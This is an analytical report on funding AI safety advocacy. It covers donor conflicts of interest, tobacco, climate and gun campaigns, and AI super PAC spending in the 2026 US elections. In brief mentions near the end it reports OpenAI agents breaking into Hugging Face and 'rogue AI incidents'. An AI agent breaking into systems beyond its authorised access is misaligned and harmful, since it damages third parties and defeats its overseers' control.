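Moskovitz and Tuna could answer the main financial question by naming the nonprofit that holds their Anthropic stake and saying how many shares it has and who decides when to sell them. If the nonprofit sold all its shares, it would no longer lose money from a law that hurt Anthropic. Tallinn could publish his holdings as well.

Coefficient could list which donor paid for each policy grant, which would help resolve the argument over Good Ventures. It could also publish how many advocacy proposals it rejects, grouped by what they ask governments to do. Outsiders could then see whether the rejection rate for pause groups changed as Anthropic grew more valuable, though a high rate would not prove bias, since those groups' proposals might be worse. Grantmakers who own shares in an AI developer, or whose spouse works at one, could stay out of decisions about groups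 that want it regulated.

Grantees can also protect their independence by refusing some gifts. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large developers. When Transformer asked in early 2026, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from developers' staff.

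A strict policy on donations will mean turning down more money once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares. Groups that refuse this money will have to compete for staff with groups that accept it, and could end up much smaller. Donors with no stake in AI could reserve their own money for the groups that refuse.

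## What foundation-funded campaigns achieved on tobacco, climate and guns

The laws on frontier AI are too new to show whether outside donors can beat an industry. But American foundations and billionaires have funded campaigns against tobacco companies since the early 1990s, and against fossil fuel and gun companies. The tobacco campaign ended in higher taxes, smoke-free workplaces and federal regulation. The climate campaign lost its biggest fight in Congress but did better against individual power plants. The gun campaign won laws in some states and a modest federal act. Other forces also contributed to each of these results, so the donors can claim only part of the credit.

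### The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and tobacco

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health funder, began its campaign against tobacco in 1991 and had spent nearly $700 million on it by 2009, according to Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013), a rough draft of a history of the campaign.

The foundation first funded research, launching a $5 million programme in 1992 to study which government policies reduce smoking. One grantee, the economist Frank Chaloupka, showed that higher prices cut smoking among teenagers and young adults, which helped advocates argue for cigarette taxes. Another, John Slade, searched court documents, patents and industry newsletters for evidence that tobacco met the legal definition of a drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited Slade's work in 1996 when it tried to regulate nicotine. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress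 had not given the agency that power, so campaigners needed a new law.

Open Philanthropy later favoured the same order for AI, with research before advocacy. But the tobacco funder left little time between the two, approving its first $10 million for state coalitions in 1993, the same year it began funding individual research projects.

That money started SmokeLess States, which eventually cost about $100 million and supported coalitions in 48 states. From 2000 the foundation required the coalitions to work only on policy, mainly cigarette taxes, smoke-free laws and insurance cover for people trying to quit. Because the foundation could not pay for lobbying, each coalition had to raise matching money elsewhere and use that to lobby. A foundation that wanted AI legislation could copy this arrangement, and it would also learn from the matching requirement which groups had other supporters.

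During the programme, 35 of the states raised their cigarette taxes, by an average of 51 cents a pack, and ten passed clean indoor air laws. Eight coalitions defeated or blocked preemption bills, which in tobacco policy were usually state bills to stop cities from passing stricter rules.

In 1996 the foundation also created what became the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a national centre to counter the industry's Tobacco Institute. It gave the centre $84 million in three grants.

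Chaloupka (2011) estimated that tax rises, smoke-free laws and the price rises that followed a legal settlement had left the United States with 5.3 million fewer smokers by 2010 and had prevented about 60,000 deaths. If the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation had caused the entire reduction in smokers, it would have spent about $130 per person, but it does not claim this. In the foundation's *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011), the evaluators decided they could not divide the credit among the funders and advocates involved.

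The money may still have been well spent. Evaluators of one local project, in Tucson, estimated that it cost $3,789 for each person who quit or never started. They considered that good value, though they had no control group. Ignoring inflation, the foundation would have matched that cost per person if it had caused 3.5% of the national reduction.

The foundation's contribution was probably small. Cigarette consumption per person halved between 1960 and 2000, and much of that fall came before the foundation got involved. The federal government also funded tobacco control, and according to the National Academies, every state had some of that money by the mid-1990s. Chaloupka found that support for SmokeLess States coalitions was associated with more and stronger tobacco laws, but a state where people already disliked smoking might have formed a better coalition and passed more laws anyway.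 Chaloupka had also received funding from the foundation. According to the draft history, the foundation's evaluations rarely explain how a coalition won a vote, and general histories of the tobacco fight contain little about philanthropy.

In 2003 the foundation decided to wind down its tobacco work and concentrate on obesity. The coalitions tended to fade once the money ran out, and smoking rates levelled off between 2004 and 2009. The laws stayed in force, which gives donors who may lose interest a reason to aim for legislation. But inflation gradually erodes the value of a cigarette tax, so someone still has to campaign for increases.

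### What the lawsuits added

In the mid-1990s, state attorneys general began suing cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids helped negotiate a national deal, by many accounts on the White House's behalf, and angered campaigners who opposed any bargain with the industry. The deal failed in the Senate. In 1998 the companies settled with 46 states on terms that suited them better but still had to pay $206 billion over 25 years, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris's documents.

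The settlement raised cigarette prices, which discouraged smoking. Chaloupka attributed about 3.7 million of the 5.3 million drop in the number of smokers to taxes and settlement price rises combined. Some of the success that donors cite therefore came from lawsuits brought by state officials.

States spent very little of the proceeds on preventing smoking. Over the following decade, they received $203.5 billion in tobacco revenue and spent $6.5 billion of it, about 3%, on prevention and help with quitting, as health groups complained in the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *A Decade of Broken Promises* (2008). AI campaigners who expect penalties to pay for oversight would need the law to require it.

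The lawsuits also changed how Philip Morris behaved. Through the 1980s, tobacco companies routinely denied that nicotine was addictive, partly because admitting it would hurt them in court. After heavy legal losses and a collapse in public opinion, Philip Morris, which was also preparing for regulation, conceded to a Senate committee in 1997 that smoking was addictive "under some definitions".

### How Philip Morris came to support regulation

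In 2009 Congress finally gave the FDA authority over tobacco, in a law that Philip Morris supported. Its main American rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the law, which critics nicknamed the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris sold about half the country's cigarettes, and smaller brands would struggle to win smokers away from Marlboro if nobody could advertise freely.

*Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) described the law as a deal between health groups and the company. The table shows the main things each side got.

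| What health groups got | What Philip Morris got |
|---|---|
| The FDA can order companies to reduce nicotine | The FDA cannot require zero nicotine or ban cigarettes |
| A ban on many flavours, such as strawberry and chocolate | An exemption for menthol, which the FDA could later remove |
| New products need FDA approval | Products on sale by 15 February 2007 do not |
| States can regulate tobacco advertising again | States cannot set their own product standards, except on fire safety |
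| Companies pay fees that fund the regulator | The industry has three non-voting seats on the FDA's tobacco advisory committee |

These terms fit the earlier formula, *R* + *S* > *C*. The limits on advertising and new products gave the market leader a large gain over its rivals (*R*), and the guarantee that cigarettes would stay legal limited its costs (*C*). Philip Morris may also have hoped for savings in court (*S*). In a 1998 legal paper, it proposed that adults accept the "inherent" risks of smoking while the government kept them informed and made sure manufacturers added no further risks. Glantz and colleagues took this to mean that the company expected regulation to shift legal responsibility away from it.

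They also found that Philip Morris had been planning for FDA legislation for well over a decade. In 1996 it began Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan to restore its reputation and political influence. In 1999, while the industry was still publicly fighting the FDA in court, a company presentation quoted in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* advised that on unsettled scientific questions it would be "desirable to work with regulators".

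Glantz and colleagues thought health groups had settled for too little. The groups had negotiated the basic terms when Republicans looked likely to stay in power. By 2009 the groups had a sympathetic president and a court ruling that Philip Morris and other companies had violated racketeering law, but they did not renegotiate.

Earlier compromises had also turned out badly. In 1965 Congress required warning labels but overrode state and local controls on cigarette advertising. The labels later helped companies defend themselves in court. In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio, so broadcasters no longer had to carry free anti-smoking messages, which had influenced people more than the advertisements had.

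Supporters of the 2009 deal also had reasons for it. The FDA had lacked authority over tobacco for nine years, and the market leader's support probably made the bill easier to pass. Glantz and colleagues cited airline smoking bans as proof that health groups could beat the industry without a bargain. But those bans cost cigarette companies far less than FDA regulation might, and flight attendants had an obvious reason to want them.

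Cigarette makers kept fighting after the law passed. The FDA proposed large picture warnings for cigarette packs in 2011, but the companies sued and a court struck the warnings down in 2012. The agency issued a new set in 2020, which litigation was still delaying in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*. Donors who pay to pass a law may therefore also need to fund its defense. Anthropic's support for SB 53 was a milder case of a company backing rules it could accept, since that law did much less to hold back its rivals.

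Michael Bloomberg, the media billionaire and former mayor of New York, started a tobacco control programme for low- and middle-income countries in 2006 and has since committed more than $1 billion to it. His money supported local campaigners, government staff and policies that the World Health Organization recommended, such as higher taxes and smoke-free public places. The programme's overall effect is as hard to isolate as that of SmokeLess States, because a global tobacco treaty had taken effect in 2005.

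The effect of foundation funding is easier to judge in Uruguay. Philip Morris International brought an international claim against the country in 2010 over its cigarette packaging rules. Bloomberg helped to pay for the defence, and Uruguay won in 2016. Without that help, a small country might well have weakened its rules to avoid the legal costs.

### The failed cap-and-trade bill

A cap-and-trade law limits a country's total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lets companies trade them. In August 2007 a report for environmental foundations, *Design to Win*, made a cap on US emissions one of its priorities. Donors were giving about $200 million a year worldwide to the causes it recommended, and it called for another $600 million. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) says large foundations then committed more than $1.1 billion over five years through a new organisation, ClimateWorks,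 though only part of that could go towards a bill in Congress.

The main alliance behind the bill was the US Climate Action Partnership, or USCAP, which brought environmental groups together with companies such as General Electric, DuPont and BP. By the end of 2008 it had 32 members. *The Too Polite Revolution* (Bartosiewicz and Miley, 2013) found that the companies joined because they expected Congress to act and wanted to help write the law. "You’re either at the table or on the menu," a DuPont manager told Bartosiewicz and Miley. The companies also wanted a federal system that would replace state rules. In 2007 the head of ConocoPhillips, another member, told investors that he didn't want fifty states to have fifty programmes. AI developers now make a similar complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

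The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Supporters never found the 60 votes they needed in the Senate, and the majority leader gave up in July 2010.

Skocpol thought the USCAP bargain was lopsided. A company could negotiate inside the alliance while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against the result. The environmental groups had no similar option, because campaigning for something tougher would have broken up the alliance. They repeatedly gave ground on free permits for polluters, and they had no other plan when the companies failed to win over enough senators. Advocates who rely on an AI developer's support could end up in the same position if the developer's trade association opposes the bill.

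### Whether money decided it

Industry lobbied hard, but Matthew Nisbet of American University suggested in his 2011 report *Climate Shift* that the environmentalists' campaign may have been the best-financed political cause in history. He estimated that nine foundations distributed at least $368 million for climate and energy work between 2008 and 2010, according to the university's announcement, *In cap and trade fight, environmentalists had spending edge over opponents* (2011).

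Robert Brulle, a sociologist who had reviewed Nisbet's figures, withdrew his name from the report because he thought its data contradicted the claim. He helped with a hostile reanalysis, Grist's *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists* (2011), and later published his own estimates in *The climate lobby* (2018). The table shows how much the estimates depend on what is counted.

| What is counted | Supporters or green groups | Opponents or industry | Source |
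|---|---|---|---|
| All climate and energy work by advocacy groups and trade associations, 2009 | $394 million | $259 million | Nisbet |
| The part they could use for unlimited lobbying | $75 million | $173 million | Grist, from Nisbet's data |
| Lobbying on all issues, including companies allied with each side, 2009 | $229 million | $272 million | Nisbet, quoted by Grist |
| Lobbying by environmental groups and by the oil and gas industry, 2009 | $22.4 million | $175 million | Grist |
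| Climate lobbying by green groups and renewable energy firms, and by fossil fuel, utility, transport and general business interests, 2000–2016 | 1 part | About 10 parts | Brulle |

The first two rows differ mostly because of tax law. Only 19% of the environmental groups' spending went through 501(c)(4) organisations, while about two-thirds of their opponents' money was free of lobbying limits. Bartosiewicz and Miley reported that two of the largest groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, spent about $900,000 and $770,000 on lobbying in 2009, close to the $1 million limit that the 501(h) rules set for large charities. Kim urged AI safety donors to fund 501(c)(4) groups to address the same imbalance.

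Nisbet's figure for lobbying by all allies is the least convincing. He counted the entire lobbying budgets of companies like General Electric and BP as support for the bill, though they also lobbied on many other subjects. Brulle's ratio doesn't fully separate the two sides either, because it compares the environmental groups with all utilities, including some that burned a lot of natural gas and, as he acknowledged, lobbied for the bill.

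Brulle searched federal lobbying reports for terms such as "climate change" and "cap and trade", then counted a share of each sector's spending equal to the share of its reports that mentioned them. He estimated that climate lobbying came to more than $2 billion from 2000 to 2016. Spending rose from $58 million in the 2003–04 Congress to $716 million in the 2009–10 Congress, when a law had a real chance of passing. A donor who sets a campaign budget based on what opponents spend in a quiet year could therefore be short by a factor of twelve.

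He did not test whether the lobbying defeated the bill, and noted that it had passed the House despite the imbalance. He also cited research by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues on 98 policy issues, which found that a side's resources had few consistent effects but that existing policy was very hard to change. This difficulty hurts anyone seeking a new federal AI law but helps people defending the laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed, since Congress would have to act to override them.

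Skocpol thought Nisbet had overstated the environmentalists' resources, but agreed that they had plenty of money and had used it badly. She compared them with Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups that campaigned for President Obama's health reform. The coalition raised $47 million over two years, including $27 million from the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies, and used the money to organise people across the country. When the health bill nearly failed in early 2010, the coalition's local groups pressed wavering Democrats to vote for it. Al Gore's climate organisation had $80 million to $100 million a year. It said it had field organisers in more than two dozen states, but Bartosiewicz and Miley found that it had concentrated on television and other advertising.

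The comparison fits Skocpol's wider view that groups without active members are politically weak. It also weakens the argument that the recession caused the climate bill's failure, because health reform passed in the same recession. But health reform had long been a Democratic priority and didn't threaten jobs in coal states. The congressional insiders she interviewed also dismissed the health coalition's efforts. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* adds that the climate bill would have passed without the Senate's 60-vote rule, and that everyone would now be praising USCAP's strategy.

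Nisbet and Skocpol drew different lessons for donors. Nisbet wanted more money for clean technology and for groups that could work with both parties. Skocpol wanted a broad movement behind a policy that ordinary families could understand, since she thought Republican opposition had made quiet bipartisan bargains impossible. They agreed that foundations had bet too heavily on one plan. Nisbet later studied 19 large funders and found that they had mostly kept to their old approach in the five years after the bill failed, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?*

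### Closing coal plants one at a time

The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had more success with a narrower target, coal plants. Bloomberg pledged $50 million to its Beyond Coal campaign in 2011 and another $30 million later, according to the Sierra Club, and his total eventually passed $174 million. The campaign sent lawyers to hearings at the state commissions that regulate power companies. Few environmentalists had attended those hearings before, according to the campaign's director in *How much credit can Beyond Coal claim for plant closures?* (Storrow, 2019). By 2019, 289 of the country's 530 coal plants had closed. Bloomberg Philanthropies later raised the count to 318 and credited the campaign with having "successfully retired" them.

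Natural gas had also become very cheap, because companies had learned to extract it from shale. *The Effects of Fuel Prices, Regulations, and Other Factors on U.S. Coal* (Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock, 2017) attributes 92% of the 37% fall in coal production between 2008 and 2016 to the price of gas relative to coal and 10% to environmental regulations, with small effects in both directions from everything else. On these estimates, little of the fall could be due to a campaign.

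Other researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *What's really driving coal power's demise*, published in The Conversation, describes their analysis of 348 generating units that closed or switched to gas over roughly the same period. Units that Beyond Coal targeted closed just over two years earlier than they otherwise would have. A federal air pollution rule brought closures forward by about 21 months and affected more units. Cheap gas had no significant effect.

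Both studies could be right, because one measured how much coal the country produced and the other measured when plants closed. When gas is cheap, a utility can run a coal plant half as often without closing it, then run it more if gas prices rise. The campaign may have turned a temporary drop in use into a permanent closure. But if the Sierra Club chose plants that were already in trouble, the two-year estimate is too high.

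Leah Stokes, a political scientist, told Storrow that prices alone would not have closed plants in every state, because some regulators protected the plants. Her point also explains why a modest amount of money might go far in this work. A commission that usually hears from a utility and its biggest customers may learn a lot from one more good lawyer. Once agencies start to interpret the new state laws, AI donors could pay for charities' lawyers to argue before them, generally without using up the charities' lobbying allowance.

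### Guns

The Chicago-based Joyce Foundation began funding work on gun violence in 1993. Its research grants became more valuable three years later, when Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using injury-prevention money to promote gun control. The agency took this as a warning and largely stopped funding studies of guns, and Congress did not provide new money for such research until late 2019. Because the foundation paid for work that the government would not fund for more than twenty years, its contribution is easier to see than the tobacco funder's. But the research did little by itself to persuade Congress.

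Bloomberg has been the movement's largest political donor. In 2014 he pledged $50 million to Everytown for Gun Safety, which combined his coalition of mayors with Moms Demand Action, a network of local volunteers who could fill a hearing room. Shannon Watts had started the network after a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012.

The gun-control groups' main opponent, the National Rifle Association (NRA), had money and a much longer-established membership. It claimed about five million members, many of whom it reached through shooting clubs, training courses and magazines. They tended to choose candidates based on guns, whereas most supporters of gun control cared more about other issues. In April 2013, four months after the Sandy Hook school shooting, a bill to extend background checks won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed, even though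 polls put public support at around 90%. AI campaigners who rely on polls may likewise find that public support doesn't win them enough votes.

Gun control groups then turned to the states. In 2016 Everytown backed ballot measures on background checks in Nevada and Maine, and supporters heavily outspent opponents in both. Nevada's measure passed by less than a percentage point, while Maine's failed. In 2018, after a shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle and let courts take guns from people judged dangerous. Students who survived the shooting had lobbied for the law in person, and they were more persuasive than most advocates donors could have hired.

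Congress passed its first major gun law in nearly thirty years in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act added checks on buyers under 21 and helped states pay for programmes to disarm dangerous people. It did not require background checks on all sales. Fifteen Republican senators voted for it. Everytown's decade of organising probably helped, but the law also followed a massacre and came after scandals over its leaders' spending had weakened the NRA.

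The courts, which had helped against tobacco, mostly helped the gun industry. Cities began suing gun makers in the late 1990s, partly imitating the tobacco cases. Congress responded in 2005 by shielding manufacturers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Families of Sandy Hook victims still used an exception for unlawful marketing to obtain a $73 million settlement from the rifle maker's insurers in 2022. But the Supreme Court struck down New York's limits on carrying guns in public the same day the Senate passed the new federal law.

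### Which conditions hold for AI

The table compares the campaigns on five conditions that might explain their results. The entries are rough judgements, and four past cases are too few to show which condition mattered most.

| Condition | Tobacco | Cap and trade | Coal plants | Guns | AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Yes | Few | Some | Yes | Few |
| Help from courts | Yes | Some | Yes | Little | Little so far |
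| State or local wins | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Organised members | Some | Few | Yes | Yes, on both sides | Few |
| A split industry | Yes | Yes | Some | Little | Yes |
| Result | Taxes, smoke-free laws, federal regulation | No law | Earlier closures | State laws and a modest federal act | State laws on transparency and audits |

Divisions within industry were evidently not enough to pass the cap-and-trade bill, nor were visible victims enough to pass gun control in 2013. Tobacco campaigners had some of each advantage and several decades to use them.

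AI campaigners have their best chance in the states, where they have already won laws. A state law can affect a developer's practices nationwide if the developer uses the same model in every state. The campaigners also face a divided industry. Anthropic has opposed OpenAI over liability and other companies over audits, so when one developer calls a bill unworkable, legislators can cite another that disagrees. But Philip Morris and the companies in USCAP used their support to shape the terms of regulation, and Anthropic's private draft bill suggests that Anthropic would do the same.

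AI had produced no disaster comparable to Sandy Hook by late 2026. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face killed nobody, and PauseAI UK's surge in sign-ups came from fear of what AI might do later. Campaigns about present harms, such as those to children, have an advantage over campaigns about extinction because people who have lost a child can testify to a legislature about a harm they have suffered. A law passed for those victims might also require some of the testing that donors worried about catastrophe want.

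Few AI groups have members who could press a legislator for years, as the NRA's did. But the movement has supporters inside AI companies, and they can be hard to replace. The tobacco industry had whistleblowers, but AI researchers may have helped stop a $25 million political gift by objecting at work.

Donors may still be able to make the most difference in the courts. Lawsuits raised cigarette prices, exposed tobacco companies' documents and helped push Philip Morris towards accepting regulation. Gun makers got Congress to protect them from lawsuits before the same thing could happen to them. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in 2026 would have given AI developers similar protection from lawsuits over catastrophes. By funding campaigns against such protections, donors could preserve the option of lawsuits that nobody can yet bring, and they would have the advantage of defending existing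 law.

Federal preemption of state laws could do lasting damage in the same way. Health groups accepted it in 1965 in return for warning labels, and needed 44 years to win back the states' power over cigarette advertising. Smoking kills slowly enough that they had time to recover from that mistake, but AI campaigners might have less time to reverse a similar one.

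## What political money bought in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the best-known AI group in the 2026 congressional elections, also had preemption as its main goal. It wanted a single federal rulebook to override the states' laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. People who wanted stricter rules soon set up their own super PACs, which had outspent it by November.

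### Leading the Future and the crypto model

The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. Greg and Anna Brockman gave the same amount between them before they pulled back. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that these donors gave $125 million in total, including further money from Andreessen and Horowitz's firm.

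Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake built up a huge fund, attacked candidates who favoured strict regulation and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. In 2024 crypto super PACs spent $40 million on the Ohio Senate race, and Fairshake took credit when the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat.

This model relies on legislators' fear of being targeted. No AI group has the roughly $3.5 billion it would take to spend $8 million in each of the 435 House districts. But if a few well-publicised defeats persuade other legislators that they could be next, a group can influence them without spending anything in their districts.

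To work with both parties, Leading the Future gave $20 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A Think Big advertisement praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while one from American Mission called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Neither mentioned AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that advertisements from both sides of the AI dispute often left the subject out, so voters who responded to such advertisements were not endorsing anyone's AI policy.

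### Three opposing strategies

Public First also worked with both Democrats, through Jobs and Democracy, and Republicans, through Defending Our Values. Its 501(c)(4) arm, which does not have to name its donors, passed $24.3 million to the network's three super PACs. Anthropic had barred the group from using the company's gifts on elections.

Leading the Future named its main donors, but some of its spending was hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the group routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations and that a watchdog alleged this broke disclosure rules.

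Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that tech workers and unions helped fund, focused on defeating candidates the industry supported. Tomorrow Together had a more partisan plan. It announced $4 million of spending and opposed Republicans in close races. Its leaders are Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Gage describes both groups as populists who worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself.

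These strategies can conflict. Public First wants Republicans to support AI safety, because a federal law will probably need some of their votes. Tomorrow Together wants Democrats to be known as the party that stands up to the AI industry. The more Tomorrow Together succeeds, the more Republicans may see AI regulation as a Democratic cause.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. By February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First's Democratic arm had spent $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

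Estimates of the final total vary. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put the split at about $15 million for Bores and more than $8.1 million against him. Fortune (2026) reported $19 million for him, probably because it included other safety groups such as Dream NYC.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote without major spending by AI groups on his behalf. Lasher told the two AI companies behind the fight, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

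Bores, Leading the Future's main target, lost even though his supporters spent about twice as much as the group did. The result does not show that the group's advertisements caused his defeat. He might have lost without them, or finished further behind without Public First's help. When both sides spend millions in the same district, the result reflects the difference between the effects of their spending, and each effect could have been large or close to zero.

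The win did little for Leading the Future's policy aims. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, as Hashim and Irwin noted. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

A state senator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill could see from the race that the bill might attract $8 million in attacks but also $15 million in support. Public First's money may therefore have reduced the threat to other legislators even though its candidate lost.

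### What the two sides spent

Leading the Future otherwise did well in the primaries. When CNBC counted, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. In March, Public First's $1.6 million may have mattered more in North Carolina, where the race was close enough that even a small effect could have decided it. Representative Valerie Foushee led her primary by just over 1,000 votes and faced a recount (Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026)).

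Gage reports that by 6 November industry-aligned committees had spent $27.9 million and the safety and populist committees $44.4 million, for a total of $72.3 million. These figures appear to cover both the primaries and the general election, since Hashim and Irwin had already put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million in mid-October, including its money against Bores. The two largest networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, which would leave less than $22 million of the total for the general election.

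*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) gives a higher total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, with $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans. Committees' post-election reports, due on 3 December, should give firmer figures than these early counts.

Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that contested general-election races had received only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending. The general election was therefore a weaker test of AI money's influence than total spending suggests.

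### How the candidates did

The table gives the general-election results that Gage compiled for each network.

| Network | What it did | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Supported candidates in both parties | Won in safe seats and one Florida race; lost the South Carolina Senate race and House races in Montana and North Carolina |
| Public First | Supported candidates in both parties | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
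| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed five candidates | All five lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |

In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, with estimates ranging from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The industry's support may have hurt Graham by making the nickname more believable.

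It is less clear that Leading the Future's spending failed in North Carolina. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, recorded its $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout as primary spending, and she won the primary. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election, which she lost.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed ten candidates between them, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. Adding up each group's targets gives 11 because both opposed Jon Husted in Ohio.

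### Why wins and losses say little about money

Democrats took control of Congress and gained more than 40 House seats. If each of the nine Republicans had an 80% chance of losing without any AI money, and the races were independent, the chance of all nine losing would have been about 13%. At 90% each, it would have been about 39%. The true chance was probably higher, because a national swing affects many races at once.

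The race in Florida's 25th district shows how much party mattered. The industry's network, Leading the Future, backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while the safety network, Public First, backed his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, although Leading the Future lost most of its other close races that year.

Large donors with other interests also did badly. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reports that Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. In Ohio, crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he beat Husted. Since that much money could not save Husted, there is little reason to credit his defeat to the two AI groups' far smaller campaigns against him.

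Safe seats, by contrast, inflate win rates. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was already a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake's spokesman could still advertise a success rate of about 92%. Backing a certain winner doesn't change who holds the seat, though it may earn the legislator's gratitude.

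Groups that attack candidates can improve their record by choosing weak opponents. Tomorrow Together announced its targets in October, after polls had shown which Republicans were in trouble. That was a sensible use of money, since advertisements are more likely to change the result of a close race, but it also means many of the targets would have lost anyway.

Hashim and Irwin blamed Leading the Future's difficulties partly on rogue AI incidents in the preceding months and the backlash against them. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, a figure that covers concerns about both electricity bills and extinction.

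A few results are harder to attribute to the Democratic wave:

- Scott Wiener won in San Francisco, which would almost certainly have elected a Democrat in any year. Public First had given $3 million to a super PAC supporting him.
- Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, lost after Guardrails Alliance opposed him. White still considered the race too close to call the morning after the election, so a modest campaign could have made the difference.
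- Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican whom Public First had supported, kept his Senate seat. But Public First spent only $263,000 on his primary, while Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his general-election opponent.

The case for an effect is strongest in Gomez's race, but he may have lost for local reasons.

### What would isolate the effect

The best evidence would come from an experiment. A super PAC could list pairs of similar races before the campaign and toss a coin to decide which race in each pair received its money. Few super PACs would agree to this, since they would have to ignore some of their best opportunities. The experiment would also need many more seats than the 68 on which AI super PACs spent money. If results in similar districts typically differ by four percentage points for unrelated reasons, it would need about 250 funded districts and 250 unfunded ones to have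 an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect.

A group could instead use smaller areas, showing its advertisements in a randomly chosen half of the towns in one state. It could then compare the change in each party's vote since the last election between those towns and the rest. This would measure whether an advertisement persuaded people who saw it, though some voters in the other towns might hear about it too.

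Without an experiment, researchers could compare each candidate's result with a forecast made before the AI money arrived, adjusted for the national swing. Suppose a forecast had a Republican losing by two points, the national swing then moved similar districts six points towards Democrats, and the candidate lost by nine. The adjusted forecast would be an eight-point loss, leaving one point to explain. If a group had spent $600,000 against that candidate, its spending would be only one of the local influences that could account for that point.

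These methods would all miss the effect Leading the Future wanted most, deterring legislators. To measure deterrence, researchers could check whether state legislators who hoped to run for Congress sponsored fewer AI bills after the attacks on Bores than colleagues with no such plans. The spending may also have made AI more prominent everywhere, as Bores thought, and a comparison between districts would miss a change that affected them all equally.

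### What the winners have proposed

Members first elected in November take their seats in January, so they have not yet voted on a binding rule. Representative-elect Wiener called for "very strong action" on AI in the new Congress (Lotz, 2026). Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, went further in October, calling for a ban on superintelligent AI. Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI conservative group, spent about $1 million supporting his opponent.

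Sitting members of Congress have already produced detailed bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal safety standards, liability for harm to outsiders, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
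| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act would introduce licensing, and the SAFE AI Act could let the government prohibit fully automated AI research. Both go well beyond the state laws passed so far. Leading the Future was founded to get a federal law that overrides stronger state laws, and none of the three bills would do that.

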